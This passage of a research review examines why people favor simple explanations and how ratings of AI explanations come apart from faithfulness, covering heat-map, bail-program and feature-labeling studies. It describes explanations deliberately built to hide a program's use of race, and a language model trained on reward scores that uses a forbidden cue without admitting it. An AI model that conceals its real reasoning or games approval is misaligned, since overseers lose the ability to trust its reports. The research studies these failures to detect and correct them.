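With two power modes, the preference reversed almost exactly, as the correct calculation requires. This supports the idea that people had been neglecting absences, with two reservations. First, the wording did not shift these judgments significantly more when causes were common than when they were rare, although it did for judgments of the starting probabilities. Second, the wording gave both explanations three stated causes, so they probably took similar effort to read. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo acknowledge that ease of processing may contribute to the bias in their other scenarios.

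Ignoring the absence of other diseases cannot explain the whole bias on planet Zorg either, because the pair of diseases was more likely with or without counting absences. Two thirds of participants chose the single disease when it was half as likely as the pair, a ratio that leaves absences out. If "one disease" meant that disease and no other, it was only about a fifth as likely as the pair.

Ignoring what an explanation leaves out is often sensible. If Alice gets a glass of water, the obvious explanation is that she was thirsty. There is usually no need to add that she was not watering her plants or putting out a fire. The habit causes errors when an omitted possibility is likely and would change the answer.

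People can make a similar error even when they know something is missing. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence*, gave participants the background facts of legal disputes and asked them to predict how a jury would decide. Some participants also read one side's arguments, and others read both sides'. Those who read one side knew they were missing the other side's arguments, and could have worked out much of the opposing case from the background facts. Their predictions still leaned toward the side they had read, and were less accurate but more confident than the predictions of those who read both. An account is easier to make sense of without a competing argument, and these participants apparently took that ease as a reason for confidence.

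### Saving effort or trying to be right

People relied on simplicity more when instructions stressed accuracy than when they stressed efficiency, the opposite of what we would expect if they used it to save effort. *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports this result from two studies with 766 participants, who judged whether an explanation with one cause or one with two was more likely and reported what information they had used. They generally combined simplicity with information about probability instead of using it as a replacement, and the use of simplicity was associated with slower but more accurate judgments.

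This is good evidence that people don't count causes out of laziness. It is weaker evidence against an effect of reading effort, because participants can only report the considerations they notice. Someone might deliberately count the causes in two explanations and also unknowingly favor the one that reads more smoothly. Counting causes should also improve accuracy only on problems where the explanation with fewer causes tends to be more probable.

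People also respond to the claim that an explanation is simple. In experiments with 1,312 participants, *The Allure of Simplicity* found that labeling an explanation "simplest" could bias choices beyond what the probabilities justified. The labels "most complex" and "most unifying" had no reliable effect of this kind. The "simplest" label swayed participants less when the explanations were familiar and less mathematical. Part of the preference may come from simplicity's good reputation, since a label doesn't change an explanation's causes or structure.

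People may also prefer simple explanations because they like efficient ways of doing things in general. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* reports seven experiments in which 2,820 participants considered simple and complex methods for producing an outcome. Some participants judged the methods as explanations of why the outcome had happened, and others as ways to bring it about. Both groups preferred the simple method when they had no statistics on how common or reliable the causes were, and in both groups this preference often weakened and reversed when they had such statistics. A habit specific to judging explanations would probably not produce the same pattern in choices between methods.

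### Fitting the facts together

How well an explanation holds together depends on more than the number of causes. The philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence describes the other factors. A hypothesis coheres with the facts it explains and with other hypotheses that help explain them, while contradictory propositions do not cohere. A hypothesis is more acceptable when it explains more facts, needs fewer assumptions and is analogous to explanations that already work.

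Thagard implemented his theory of explanatory coherence in a program called ECHO, which he describes in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*. ECHO represents each proposition as a unit in a network. Units for coherent propositions raise each other's activation, and units for incoherent ones lower it. The program updates all the units repeatedly until their activations settle, then accepts the hypotheses that remain active. Thagard applied ECHO to historical disputes such as Lavoisier's case for oxygen against the older theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston.

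Read and Marcus-Newhall's experiment about Cheryl tested this theory. Pregnancy coheres with all three of her symptoms, whereas a stomach virus coheres only with her upset stomach. According to Lombrozo's 2016 review, *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, participants preferred the virus when the upset stomach was the only symptom, but strongly preferred pregnancy when they had to explain all three.

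These choices fit the theory, but Lombrozo's objection in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* applies here too: pregnancy was also more probable than the three rival conditions together. If those conditions were independent and each had a probability of 10 percent, the chance of all three would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so pregnancy could be quite rare and still be more probable. Participants rated the simple explanation higher whether they were asked about probability or "goodness", so the wording of the question doesn't show whether the theory or probability explains their ratings.

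People may also prefer explanations that cover more facts because those explanations are more likely to be true. Three symptoms of pregnancy, for example, are stronger evidence for it than one. Lombrozo cites a study that told participants the patient definitely had the disease. Participants still thought a disease was a better explanation when it accounted for three symptoms instead of one. Probability cannot have been the reason, since the disease was certain in both cases.

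Looking for an explanation that covers everything can also lead people astray. In experiments that Lombrozo describes, participants studied eight imaginary creatures, four "glorps" and four "drents". Body shape was enough to classify six of them correctly, while a subtler rule about foot shape worked for all eight. People who had to explain why each creature belonged to its group found the foot rule more often than people who described the creatures, thought aloud or studied freely. In another experiment, some participants had to memorize individual cases because no such rule fit their categories. Among these participants, those who had to explain learned more slowly and made more errors than the others, apparently because they kept searching for a pattern that did not exist.

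### Satisfying explanations that explain nothing

A 2008 study by Deena Weisberg and colleagues found that technical terms can make an explanation more appealing, even though they make it harder to read. Experts and non-experts evaluated good and bad explanations of psychological findings. Some of the explanations included irrelevant neuroscience. According to Lombrozo's review, participants could generally tell the good explanations from the bad ones. The neuroscience made non-experts worse at this, mainly by making bad explanations seem less bad, but it did not have this effect on experts.

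Later studies broadly support the result but change its interpretation. Lombrozo reports that longer explanations of psychological findings also seem better, so the effect comes partly from the added length and partly from the mention of the brain. Irrelevant detail from other sciences also makes explanations seem better, and unnecessary mathematics improves people's opinion of a scientific abstract. Expertise may also give less protection when time is short. Adults with scientific training are less likely than others to accept dubious claims about purpose, such as that the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesize, but time pressure makes both groups more likely to accept them.

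In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), Cruz and Lombrozo tested the effect of jargon in nine experiments with 6,698 people. One question was why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. A circular answer, "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light", only restated what needed explaining. Another version of it added jargon about charged leptons and electromagnetic waves. They also added jargon to minimal explanations and to complete ones that gave every step between cause and effect.

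| Explanation | Satisfaction without jargon | Change in satisfaction with added jargon | Change in comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.8 | +0.68 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Minimal | 3.9 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.60 |
| Complete | 4.4 | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.55 |

Jargon raised satisfaction only when the explanation was circular, and it never made an explanation easier to understand. When jargon replaced plain words instead of adding to them, it made circular explanations more satisfying but harder to understand. People still rated circular explanations with jargon well below complete ones.

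Cruz and Lombrozo argue that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical term fills it. In another experiment, people reported fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and this accounted for a little over half of the gain in satisfaction. Invented terms such as "dryholysis" also produced a gain, so readers cannot have been relying on knowledge of what the words meant. Believing that the writer is an expert does not seem to be enough to produce the gain either, because jargon also made the source of complete explanations seem more expert without making those explanations more satisfying.

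Readers can hold this belief because they rarely test their understanding. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, then to write step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked and rate themselves again. Their ratings fell because they saw how little they could explain. Rozenblit and Keil named this overestimate of one's understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as facts and procedures, so it is not just general overconfidence.

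Cruz and Lombrozo used the same kind of exercise to counter the appeal of jargon. In an experiment with 512 people, participants rated circular explanations, wrote their own explanations of the same phenomena and then rated the originals again. Satisfaction with the explanations containing jargon fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain ones rose by 0.13. In another experiment, with 1,026 people, a follow-up question that only a complete explanation could answer also reduced jargon's advantage.

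The illusion can also affect how well readers think they could explain something to others. In the last experiment, 421 people read explanations and then produced their own. Those who had read jargon but did not repeat it were especially poor at predicting how good their own explanations would seem to others.

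## How ratings of AI explanations come apart from their accuracy

If people reward ease of reading, a less faithful tool can win a rating study. The following example uses invented numbers. Two tools explain the same model, and each has a score between 0 and 1 for faithfulness and another for ease of processing. Tool A scores 0.9 on faithfulness and 0.4 on ease. Tool B scores 0.6 and 0.9. Raters combine the two scores into

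rating = w · faithfulness + (1 − w) · ease

where w is the weight they put on faithfulness. If w is 0.3, then

Tool A: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

Tool B: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.81

Tool B is rated much higher. It would still be rated higher, by 0.75 to 0.65, if raters cared equally about faithfulness and ease. Tool A is rated higher only when w, the weight on faithfulness, is above 0.625, because its lead in faithfulness is smaller than its deficit in ease.

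The formula assumes that raters can see how faithful each tool is, but Jacovi and Goldberg argued that they can't. In that case, faithfulness can affect a rating only indirectly, for instance when a reader relies on the explanation and then makes a wrong prediction. To measure this indirect effect, researchers need to make explanations less faithful without changing how they look.

### Worse heat maps, similar ratings

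Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, with 200 people who had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants saw jagged curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into Class A and Class B, though no AI was involved. The researchers generated each curve as a random walk of 200 points, then added a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) that covered 30 of the points. The random walk also produced peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants could not easily find the added one by eye. A heat map over the curve showed them where to look, but not whether they would find a peak or a valley there.

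In one group, the highlighted stretch matched the added peak or valley. In the other three, the researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it covered the peak or valley. The heat maps' colors, smoothness and overall look stayed the same. Participants predicted the class of 20 curves with feedback after each one, and then of 20 more without feedback. The main measure was forward simulation accuracy, which is their accuracy on the second 20 curves. Guessing would give 0.5.

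| Correctness of the heat map | Average accuracy | People who could state the real rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | 2 of 48 |

People predicted clearly less accurately when the heat maps were 70 or 55 percent correct than when they were fully correct. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive, with a confidence interval that ran from a drop of 15 percentage points to a slight gain. Going from 70 to 55 percent made no meaningful difference. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 70 and 100 percent. With fully correct heat maps, some people learned to predict very well while others stayed near chance. At 70 and 55 percent, nobody scored above .75. The poorer heat maps reduced the number of people who learned to predict well, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

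Participants' sense of understanding fell much less. Among people with fully correct heat maps, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40 percent in the 70 percent group and 37 percent in the 55 percent group. Between the best and the worst heat maps, agreement dropped by a little over a third, while the margin by which accuracy exceeded guessing dropped by almost nine tenths, from .19 to .025.

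These participants had also received feedback on 20 practice predictions, so people in the lower groups had learned that about half their predictions were wrong. Raters in an ordinary study score explanations without such feedback, so their ratings may follow faithfulness even less closely.

Participants answered five questions about the quality of the explanations. In the group that saw fully correct heat maps, their answers correlated with accuracy at .28 to .43, but this relationship came mainly from people who already predicted well. In the other groups, the correlations were mostly near zero. The five answers correlated strongly with one another (.65 to .83), which suggests that they all reflected one general impression of the explanations. All these analyses of ratings were exploratory, and some used groups of fewer than 30 people.

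Good predictions did not guarantee that people knew what the AI was doing either. Of the participants shown fully correct heat maps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, but only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Nine described a wrong rule, such as the overall trend of the curve, and two reported no pattern. Some of them may have learned to recognize the right shape without being able to describe it, because abstract curves are hard to put into words. Across all four groups, roughly one participant in nine described only the highlighting when asked for the rule and never mentioned the curve.

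The experiment cannot show whether the bad heat maps were useless or drew people's attention away from the right place, because no group went without one. The heat maps differed only in faithfulness, so the experiment also cannot show what the ratings did depend on.

### Approval that depends on which causes appear

Ratings can depend on whether an explanation lists causes the reader approves of. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) demonstrated this in *How do I fool you?* with law students and a program for bail decisions. They asked 47 students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a program should use. The students most often wanted it to leave out race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a deliberately bad program, which used race and gender to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend and ignored the two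 facts the students most wanted it to use.

The program was a set of nested if-then rules, short enough to read. The researchers also built three explanations of it, each made of if-then rules. Each explanation matched the program's prediction for at least 97 percent of the defendants whose data the researchers had set aside for testing. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the program or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the program enough to deploy it.

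| What the student saw | Race and gender appear | Jail terms and missed court dates appear | Same prediction as the program | Would trust the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row covers about ten students, so one answer changes a percentage by about ten points. But the gap between 10 percent and 70 or 88 percent is too large to be due to one or two students, and the reasons students wrote down also centered on race and gender.

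An explanation can leave out race and still match a program that uses it, because other facts about a person can stand in for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a simple example in which two inputs, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The program outputs 1 whenever x₂ is at least 0, and the explanation outputs 1 whenever x₁ is at least 0. The two agree on every case that occurs, but the explanation gives the wrong input as the cause. If the program is forbidden to use x₂ but allowed to use x₁, the explanation will wrongly reassure people. Agreement between predictions, which the paper calls fidelity, therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful to the program's reasons.

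Nearly all of the students who saw race and gender in the rules correctly rejected the program. Students went wrong only when the explanation left out the fact they needed. The explanations were designed to differ in which facts they contained, so simplicity doesn't account for the result. It seems more likely that the students favored explanations that fit their prior beliefs. The same tendency would make readers of the film-review program accept "disappointed" and reject "Iran".

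The misleading explanations took little extra work to produce. Existing software searched for rules that were easy to read and close to the program's predictions. The researchers excluded race and gender from the rules and raised a rule's score for each fact it used that the students had asked for. Herman had proposed writing the reader's expectations into the formula so that everyone could see their effect. In this study, a similar term that readers didn't know about raised approval of a discriminatory program from 9 to 88 percent.

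In a small follow-up, six other students could question the software, for instance about how the program treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the program. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result fits the idea that readers do better when they choose what an explanation covers.

### Explanations that leave people close to guessing

Researchers can give people a task that a good explanation should make easier, instead of asking for their opinions. The task needs a control, because people can succeed without using the explanation. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) used a placebo explanation as a control in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*.

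Their 796 participants compared pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices and picked the one they thought would be more accurate in the real world. The researchers had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both on New York listings, where the Los Angeles model did worse. For each model, participants saw a bar chart of how much each fact about a listing had supposedly mattered to the predicted price. Some charts came from SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method. Others showed the weights of ridge and lasso regression, two simple model types that many researchers consider interpretable as they are. In the placebo group, the bars showed random numbers. All the charts had the same design.

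| Source of the bars | Correct, basic data | Correct, data with eight extra facts | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

People with random bars did better overall than people with ridge regression, and about as well as people with lasso. Dinu and colleagues suspect, though they did not test this directly, that participants who learned nothing from the bars chose the model with the smaller displayed error, even though the instructions had warned them against it. That strategy would have given the right answer on 5 of the 10 items with the basic data and 6 of 10 with the extra facts, close to the scores of the group with random bars.

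With the extra facts, people given SHAP explanations scored 19.5 percentage points above guessing, but only 9.3 points above people given a placebo of random numbers. People given Lasso explanations scored 54.3 percent, which is slightly better than guessing but almost 6 points below the placebo group. Without the placebo group, a researcher could easily have reported that both methods helped, to different degrees.

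The charts showed between 1 and 19 bars, and after adjusting for other influences, the researchers found no evidence that the number of bars affected accuracy. Participants chose between models and did not rate the charts, so the experiment does not show whether they would have found random bars as satisfying as real ones.

People find it hard to tell which parts of a model's written reasoning matter, even though it seems to need less decoding than a bar chart. Many current language models write out a long text before they answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in such a text influenced later ones. To find the right answers, they deleted only one sentence from the text and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, the deleted sentence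 had influenced the later one. They removed randomness from the model's writing so that only the deletion could cause a change, and they kept only clear cases.

Each of the 80 participants answered 50 questions based on these results. Each question asked which one of four earlier sentences had influenced a marked target sentence. Exactly one of them had. As a hint, participants saw how the target would have begun without the influential sentence. They answered 29 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best participant answered 48 percent correctly.

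One question concerned a child's math problem in which James runs three 60-meter sprints, three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options included a sentence that had already stated this distance and one in which the model wrote that it would break the problem down step by step. The right answer was the second, although the first looks like the obvious source of the target. The step-by-step sentence affected what the model wrote next, whereas the model could still get the distance from the math problem after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it.

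Lack of effort does not explain the participants' low scores. They spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, could earn bonuses for good scores, and did no better when they took longer. Education, scientific background, familiarity with reasoning models and how well people expected to do made no significant difference. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but these answers were right only about 40 percent of the time. Participants scored 37.8 percent on texts from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 percent on texts from Qwen3. The Qwen3 score is below chance, so something in those texts probably led readers to choose the wrong sentences.

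Levy and colleagues hold that readers must at least be able to trace these influences to understand the text as an account of how the model works. That is reasonable, but the test is narrow. A sentence can change the wording of the next step without changing the final answer, and a reader who wants to know why the model answered 540 meters may not care which sentence influenced which. The problems were also easy, taken from a grade-school set, so the results may differ for texts in which each step depends more on the previous one.

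The participants weren't asked how convincing they found the texts, so the results don't show whether the texts' appeal matched their accuracy. However, Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. They mention that this effect is called "adversarial helpfulness".

### Raters who prefer more detail

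People sometimes give higher ratings to longer and more complicated AI explanations, so a preference for simplicity cannot fully explain how they rate them. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied a program that uses explicit logical rules to reach conclusions, such as that a ship is fishing illegally or that fog is coming. The program records every step it takes, so the researchers could write a complete explanation and then shorten it by known amounts.

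The researchers shortened the explanation in three ways: by removing repeated facts and trivial logical steps, by removing the general rules that connect evidence to a conclusion (such as why certain weather conditions lead to fog), and by removing background knowledge. They measured complexity by counting causes, following Pacer and Lombrozo. Members of the public then read a shorter and a longer explanation side by side and rated both on five questions about understanding, detail, satisfaction, completeness and trustworthiness. After excluding careless answers, the researchers had ratings from 111 people.

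In 10 of 18 comparisons, the more complex explanation got significantly higher ratings on all five questions, though at a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. Participants especially valued the connecting rules, and one complained that the version without them was "disjointed". But when an explanation of a heatwave forecast stated that 35 degrees is more than 24 and 25, readers found this too obvious. When the only difference was repeated facts and trivial steps, 65 percent thought the longer version added nothing helpful, and the ratings did not differ significantly. Five defense specialists who did the same task also complained about repetition.

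Every detail in these explanations was a real part of the program's reasoning, so people who preferred more detail also preferred a more complete account. But they could not check whether the details were real, and Blom and colleagues did not test whether readers would have liked invented details just as much. Blom and colleagues took their questions from the same satisfaction scale that Baer and colleagues adapted. In the heat-map experiment, the answers were almost unrelated to accuracy once the explanations were partly wrong.

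*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) gives more direct evidence that length alone can mislead people. Participants judged how likely a language model's answers were to be right. They overestimated its accuracy when they read its default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers adjusted the wording to reflect the model's confidence, participants' confidence moved closer to the model's, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A bias toward length may therefore be a bigger danger in written reasoning than a bias toward brevity. This would fit the earlier findings that people rated Reddit explanations with more causes more highly and found circular answers more satisfying when jargon was added.

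Other studies find no consistent preference in either direction:

- *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) concerns explanations that describe what would have to change for a model to give a different output. People's satisfaction mostly followed how feasible, trustworthy and complete the explanation seemed. Ratings of complexity were largely independent of it.
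- Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared six styles of explanation for decisions such as a refused loan. Some styles listed every cause and others only the minimum. The styles that contrasted the decision with a different outcome, all of them minimal, were not the most preferred or the easiest to understand in general. How much people valued a style varied with the person, the situation and how much mental effort the explanation took.
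- *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the style of an explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The subject matter made a difference: confidence was a better guide to accuracy on census data than on data about students.

Shortening an explanation therefore doesn't necessarily raise its ratings, and high ratings don't necessarily come from brevity. The second property in the invented formula at the start might have to be ease of processing in one study and length or apparent completeness in another. In each case, ratings can still diverge from faithfulness as long as people give that property weight and it can vary while faithfulness stays the same.

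### Whether simplicity is to blame

To show that simplicity makes people overrate unfaithful explanations of AI, an experiment would have to vary simplicity and faithfulness separately and collect ratings for every combination. We found no such study. The closest ones vary only one property or change both together.

*Unpacking Interpretability* (Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues, 2026) varied something like simplicity while holding quality constant. It used a puzzle in which a computer tries to fit as much as possible into bins, using items of different sizes. Many such puzzles have several equally good solutions. In the main study, 73 people looked at pairs of these solutions and chose the one that was easier to understand. They tended to choose solutions that resembled the result of a simple packing rule, showed the items and bins in order of size, and left the bins with uncomplicated contents.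 The first two properties were most strongly associated with their choices.

Both solutions in each pair were optimal, so these preferences cannot have reflected a difference in quality. People evidently find some structures easier to understand than others. But a packing plan doesn't explain a model, so it can't be faithful or unfaithful to one. Participants also judged only which plan was easier to understand, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have accepted a somewhat worse plan because it was tidier.

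In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the explanations were feature attributions, and both properties had exact definitions. The measure of complexity was the number of inputs with a nonzero weight. For faithfulness, the researchers checked how closely the weights could reproduce the model's outputs on inputs near the one in question. They then looked for the weights that

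minimize the loss of faithfulness, subject to a required level of simplicity

so that each explanation was as faithful as its format allowed. How much faithfulness this costs depends on the model. If a loan program looks only at the applicant's credit score, an explanation with one nonzero weight can be perfectly faithful. If the program uses 100 facts, such an explanation has to leave out 99 of them. A simple explanation is then less faithful by necessity, and a difference in how people respond to it could come from either property.

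Nofshin and colleagues measured how well people performed with the explanations, not how they rated them. Faithfulness helped people predict a model's output and notice when it had used a forbidden input. The value of having few nonzero weights in an explanation depended on how much information the user could handle. Simplicity can therefore help a reader with little time or attention, even if it makes the explanation somewhat less accurate. This is one reason to be careful about treating a preference for simplicity as a mistake.

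The link between simplicity and overrated AI explanations is still an inference. Experiments with invented diseases show that people can favor explanations with fewer causes more than the evidence supports. The heat-map experiment shows that satisfaction falls only slightly when an explanation gets worse. These two tendencies plausibly combine when people rate explanations of AI, but the bail experiment shows that agreement with the reader's beliefs can cause a large error even when simplicity plays no role.

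### Training explanations on approval

Ratings do more harm if developers train models to raise them. Developers of language models commonly use people's preferences between responses to train a reward model, a separate network that scores new responses in place of a human judge. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Human preferences and reward model scores are normally based only on the text of a response, so they can't show whether the explanation in it matches how the language model arrived at its answer.

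Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, built two situations in which this blindness should matter. In each, a language model was told to ignore a tempting cue. In the first, the model had to solve a math problem, and its instructions included a "math book" containing the solution, which it was told not to use. In the second, the model had to choose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about someone with a stated occupation, such as a toolmaker, and was told not to rely on stereotypes.

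The reward model gave high scores to correct math answers. It lowered the score of a correct answer if the explanation mentioned using the book's solution, but not if the explanation left this out. Optimizing a language model for these scores would therefore push it toward using the solution without mentioning it, even if the model had no intent to deceive.

The researchers tested whether a model had used a cue without mentioning it by removing the cue and asking again. They replaced the solution with one for an unrelated problem, or changed "toolmaker" to "person". They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the original answer was the one the cue favored, the model changed that answer without the cue, and the explanation never mentioned the cue. The test is imperfect because an answer can change for other reasons, but the same error affects the models before and after training.

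Even before the extra training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model used the cues it was told to ignore. Having the solution available raised its math accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, but the share of explanations that mentioned the book differed by only 1.6 points.

The researchers first left the model unchanged and had the reward model pick the best of several responses. As the number of responses rose from 1 to 16, the share of stereotyped pronouns in the chosen responses rose from 56.7 to 72.4 percent. Admissions that the occupation had played a role rose less, from 23.3 to 30.3 percent. In the math task, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 percent while admissions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent. The math result is weaker evidence of silent copying than it looks, because the accuracy advantage over a model without the solution shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points.

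They then trained the language model on the scores of two reward models. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations for single responses and for the majority answer among 16 responses. The "corrected" rows show the results of a remedy they also tried.

| Training | Math, single | Math, majority | Pronouns, single | Pronouns, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
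| Smaller reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| Smaller reward model, corrected | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Larger reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Larger reward model, corrected | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Ordinary training raised the share of unfaithful explanations in six of eight comparisons, sometimes only slightly. The largest increase was on the pronoun task with the larger reward model, but the share on that task fell with the smaller one. Training on approval therefore doesn't always make explanations less faithful, and the effect depends on what the judge rewards. No people rated the explanations in this experiment, though human judges who read only the response would face the same problem. The scores also favored apparent obedience to the instructions rather than simplicity, so the result is about the dangers of training for approval in general.

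The remedy gives the reward model the missing information. Before the reward model scores a response, the researchers run the cue-removal test. If the answer changes, they append a sentence to the response saying that it used the cue, so the reward model can penalize it. In the corrected rows of the table, they added the sentence only when the original answer was the one the cue favored. A second version, which added the sentence after any change of answer, can be used without knowing the right answer but did worse on the math task. Across both versions, the remedy produced fewer unfaithful explanations than ordinary training in 14 of 16 comparisons.

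The improvement was large for pronouns but small for math, where the majority answers were still less faithful than before any training. The method also depends on knowing which cue to remove. Ferreira and colleagues knew because they had planted the cues themselves. For ordinary prompts, they suggest that a language model could look for suspicious cues and rewrite the text without them, but this would catch only influences that someone had thought to list.

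## Short labels for neurons and features, and the random-network check

Labels for the parts of a network are usually shorter than the explanations in these experiments, often just a word or phrase, and there are far more of them. Many researchers now label the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to represent another network's activations using a few features at a time. One autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand, so one language model usually writes the labels and another scores them.

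### How a feature gets its label

To label a feature, researchers run a large collection of text or images through the network and record how strongly the feature responds to each input. They keep the few inputs that activate it most, often ten or fifteen. A person or a language model then names what these inputs have in common. If they all show dogs, the label is "dogs".

The last step is to score the label. The traditional method is to show people the top inputs and ask whether the label describes them. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare automated methods, including these three:

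- In simulation, a language model reads only the label and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real responses.
- In detection, the model sorts whole passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't.
- In fuzzing, the model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.

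Each step in labeling a neuron or feature can lose detail. A dataset of only film reviews can't show how a feature responds to recipes. Keeping only the top inputs discards weaker responses, which may be to something else, and the explainer then has to summarize the remaining inputs in a phrase. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that vivid examples also make it tempting to assume that a neuron has one clearly defined function and is typical of its network.

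Researchers sometimes filter out features that are hard to describe with a short label. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), for example, instructs a language model to reject features that mix unrelated meanings and to be wary of labels that are broad lists. Features that pass such a filter are simple partly because the filter selects for simplicity.

Even an accurate label of this kind leaves out what the feature does. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) argues that labels based on activations describe only the contexts in which a feature appears, not how the model's computation would change without it.

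Some recent work looks beyond the top inputs. *DECODE* (2026) took five examples from each quarter of a feature's activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave its explainers the top ten examples as well as examples from every quarter, and its scoring included passages that activate a similar feature, which are harder to rule out. But *ScopeSAE* (2026) still used GPT-4o to label and score each feature from its top examples alone.

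### One neuron with three meanings

A label can depend on which collection of inputs researchers use. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers, and treated each number as the activation of one neuron. Among about 164,000 questions from Quora, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 included several about the meaning of a song. Among about 59,000 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones included descriptions of historical events with their dates, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each collection suggests a short, plausible label unrelated to the other two.

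To find out how common this was, the researchers had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted mix of all 768 numbers), or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

| Ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
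|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Annotators agreed on a pattern in only 14 percent of the random sets, which suggests that the top sentences did resemble each other and that the annotators were not simply imagining patterns. But the top sentences for random directions shared a pattern just as often as those for neurons, so a shared pattern is no evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent the concept. Across the study's four collections, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

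Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, BERT represents similar sentences with similar numbers, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be neighbors with something in common. Second, each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space those numbers define, so the sentences at the far end differ from one collection to the next. Third, some annotators see patterns more readily than others. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

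The samples are small, and BERT is far simpler than current language models. Some neurons also had a more consistent meaning. In about 2 percent of the pairs of a neuron and a common token, the token became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased in all four collections. The researchers recommend testing a label on several collections, which would help to distinguish consistent meanings from illusory ones.

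### A label that fits the best examples and little else

A label can also fail within a single collection. Suppose a neuron in an image network fires on 1,000 of a million pictures. The 20 pictures that activate it most all show dogs, so the explainer writes "dogs", and raters who see the same 20 pictures agree that the label fits perfectly. But only 300 of the 1,000 pictures show dogs, and the neuron does not fire on 4,700 of the collection's 5,000 dog pictures.

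We can treat the label as a prediction that the neuron fires on dogs and nothing else. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the label predicts, and precision is the share of predicted firings that occur. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

recall = 300 / 1,000 = 30%

precision = 300 / 5,000 = 6%

F1 = 2 × 0.30 × 0.06 / (0.30 + 0.06) = 0.10

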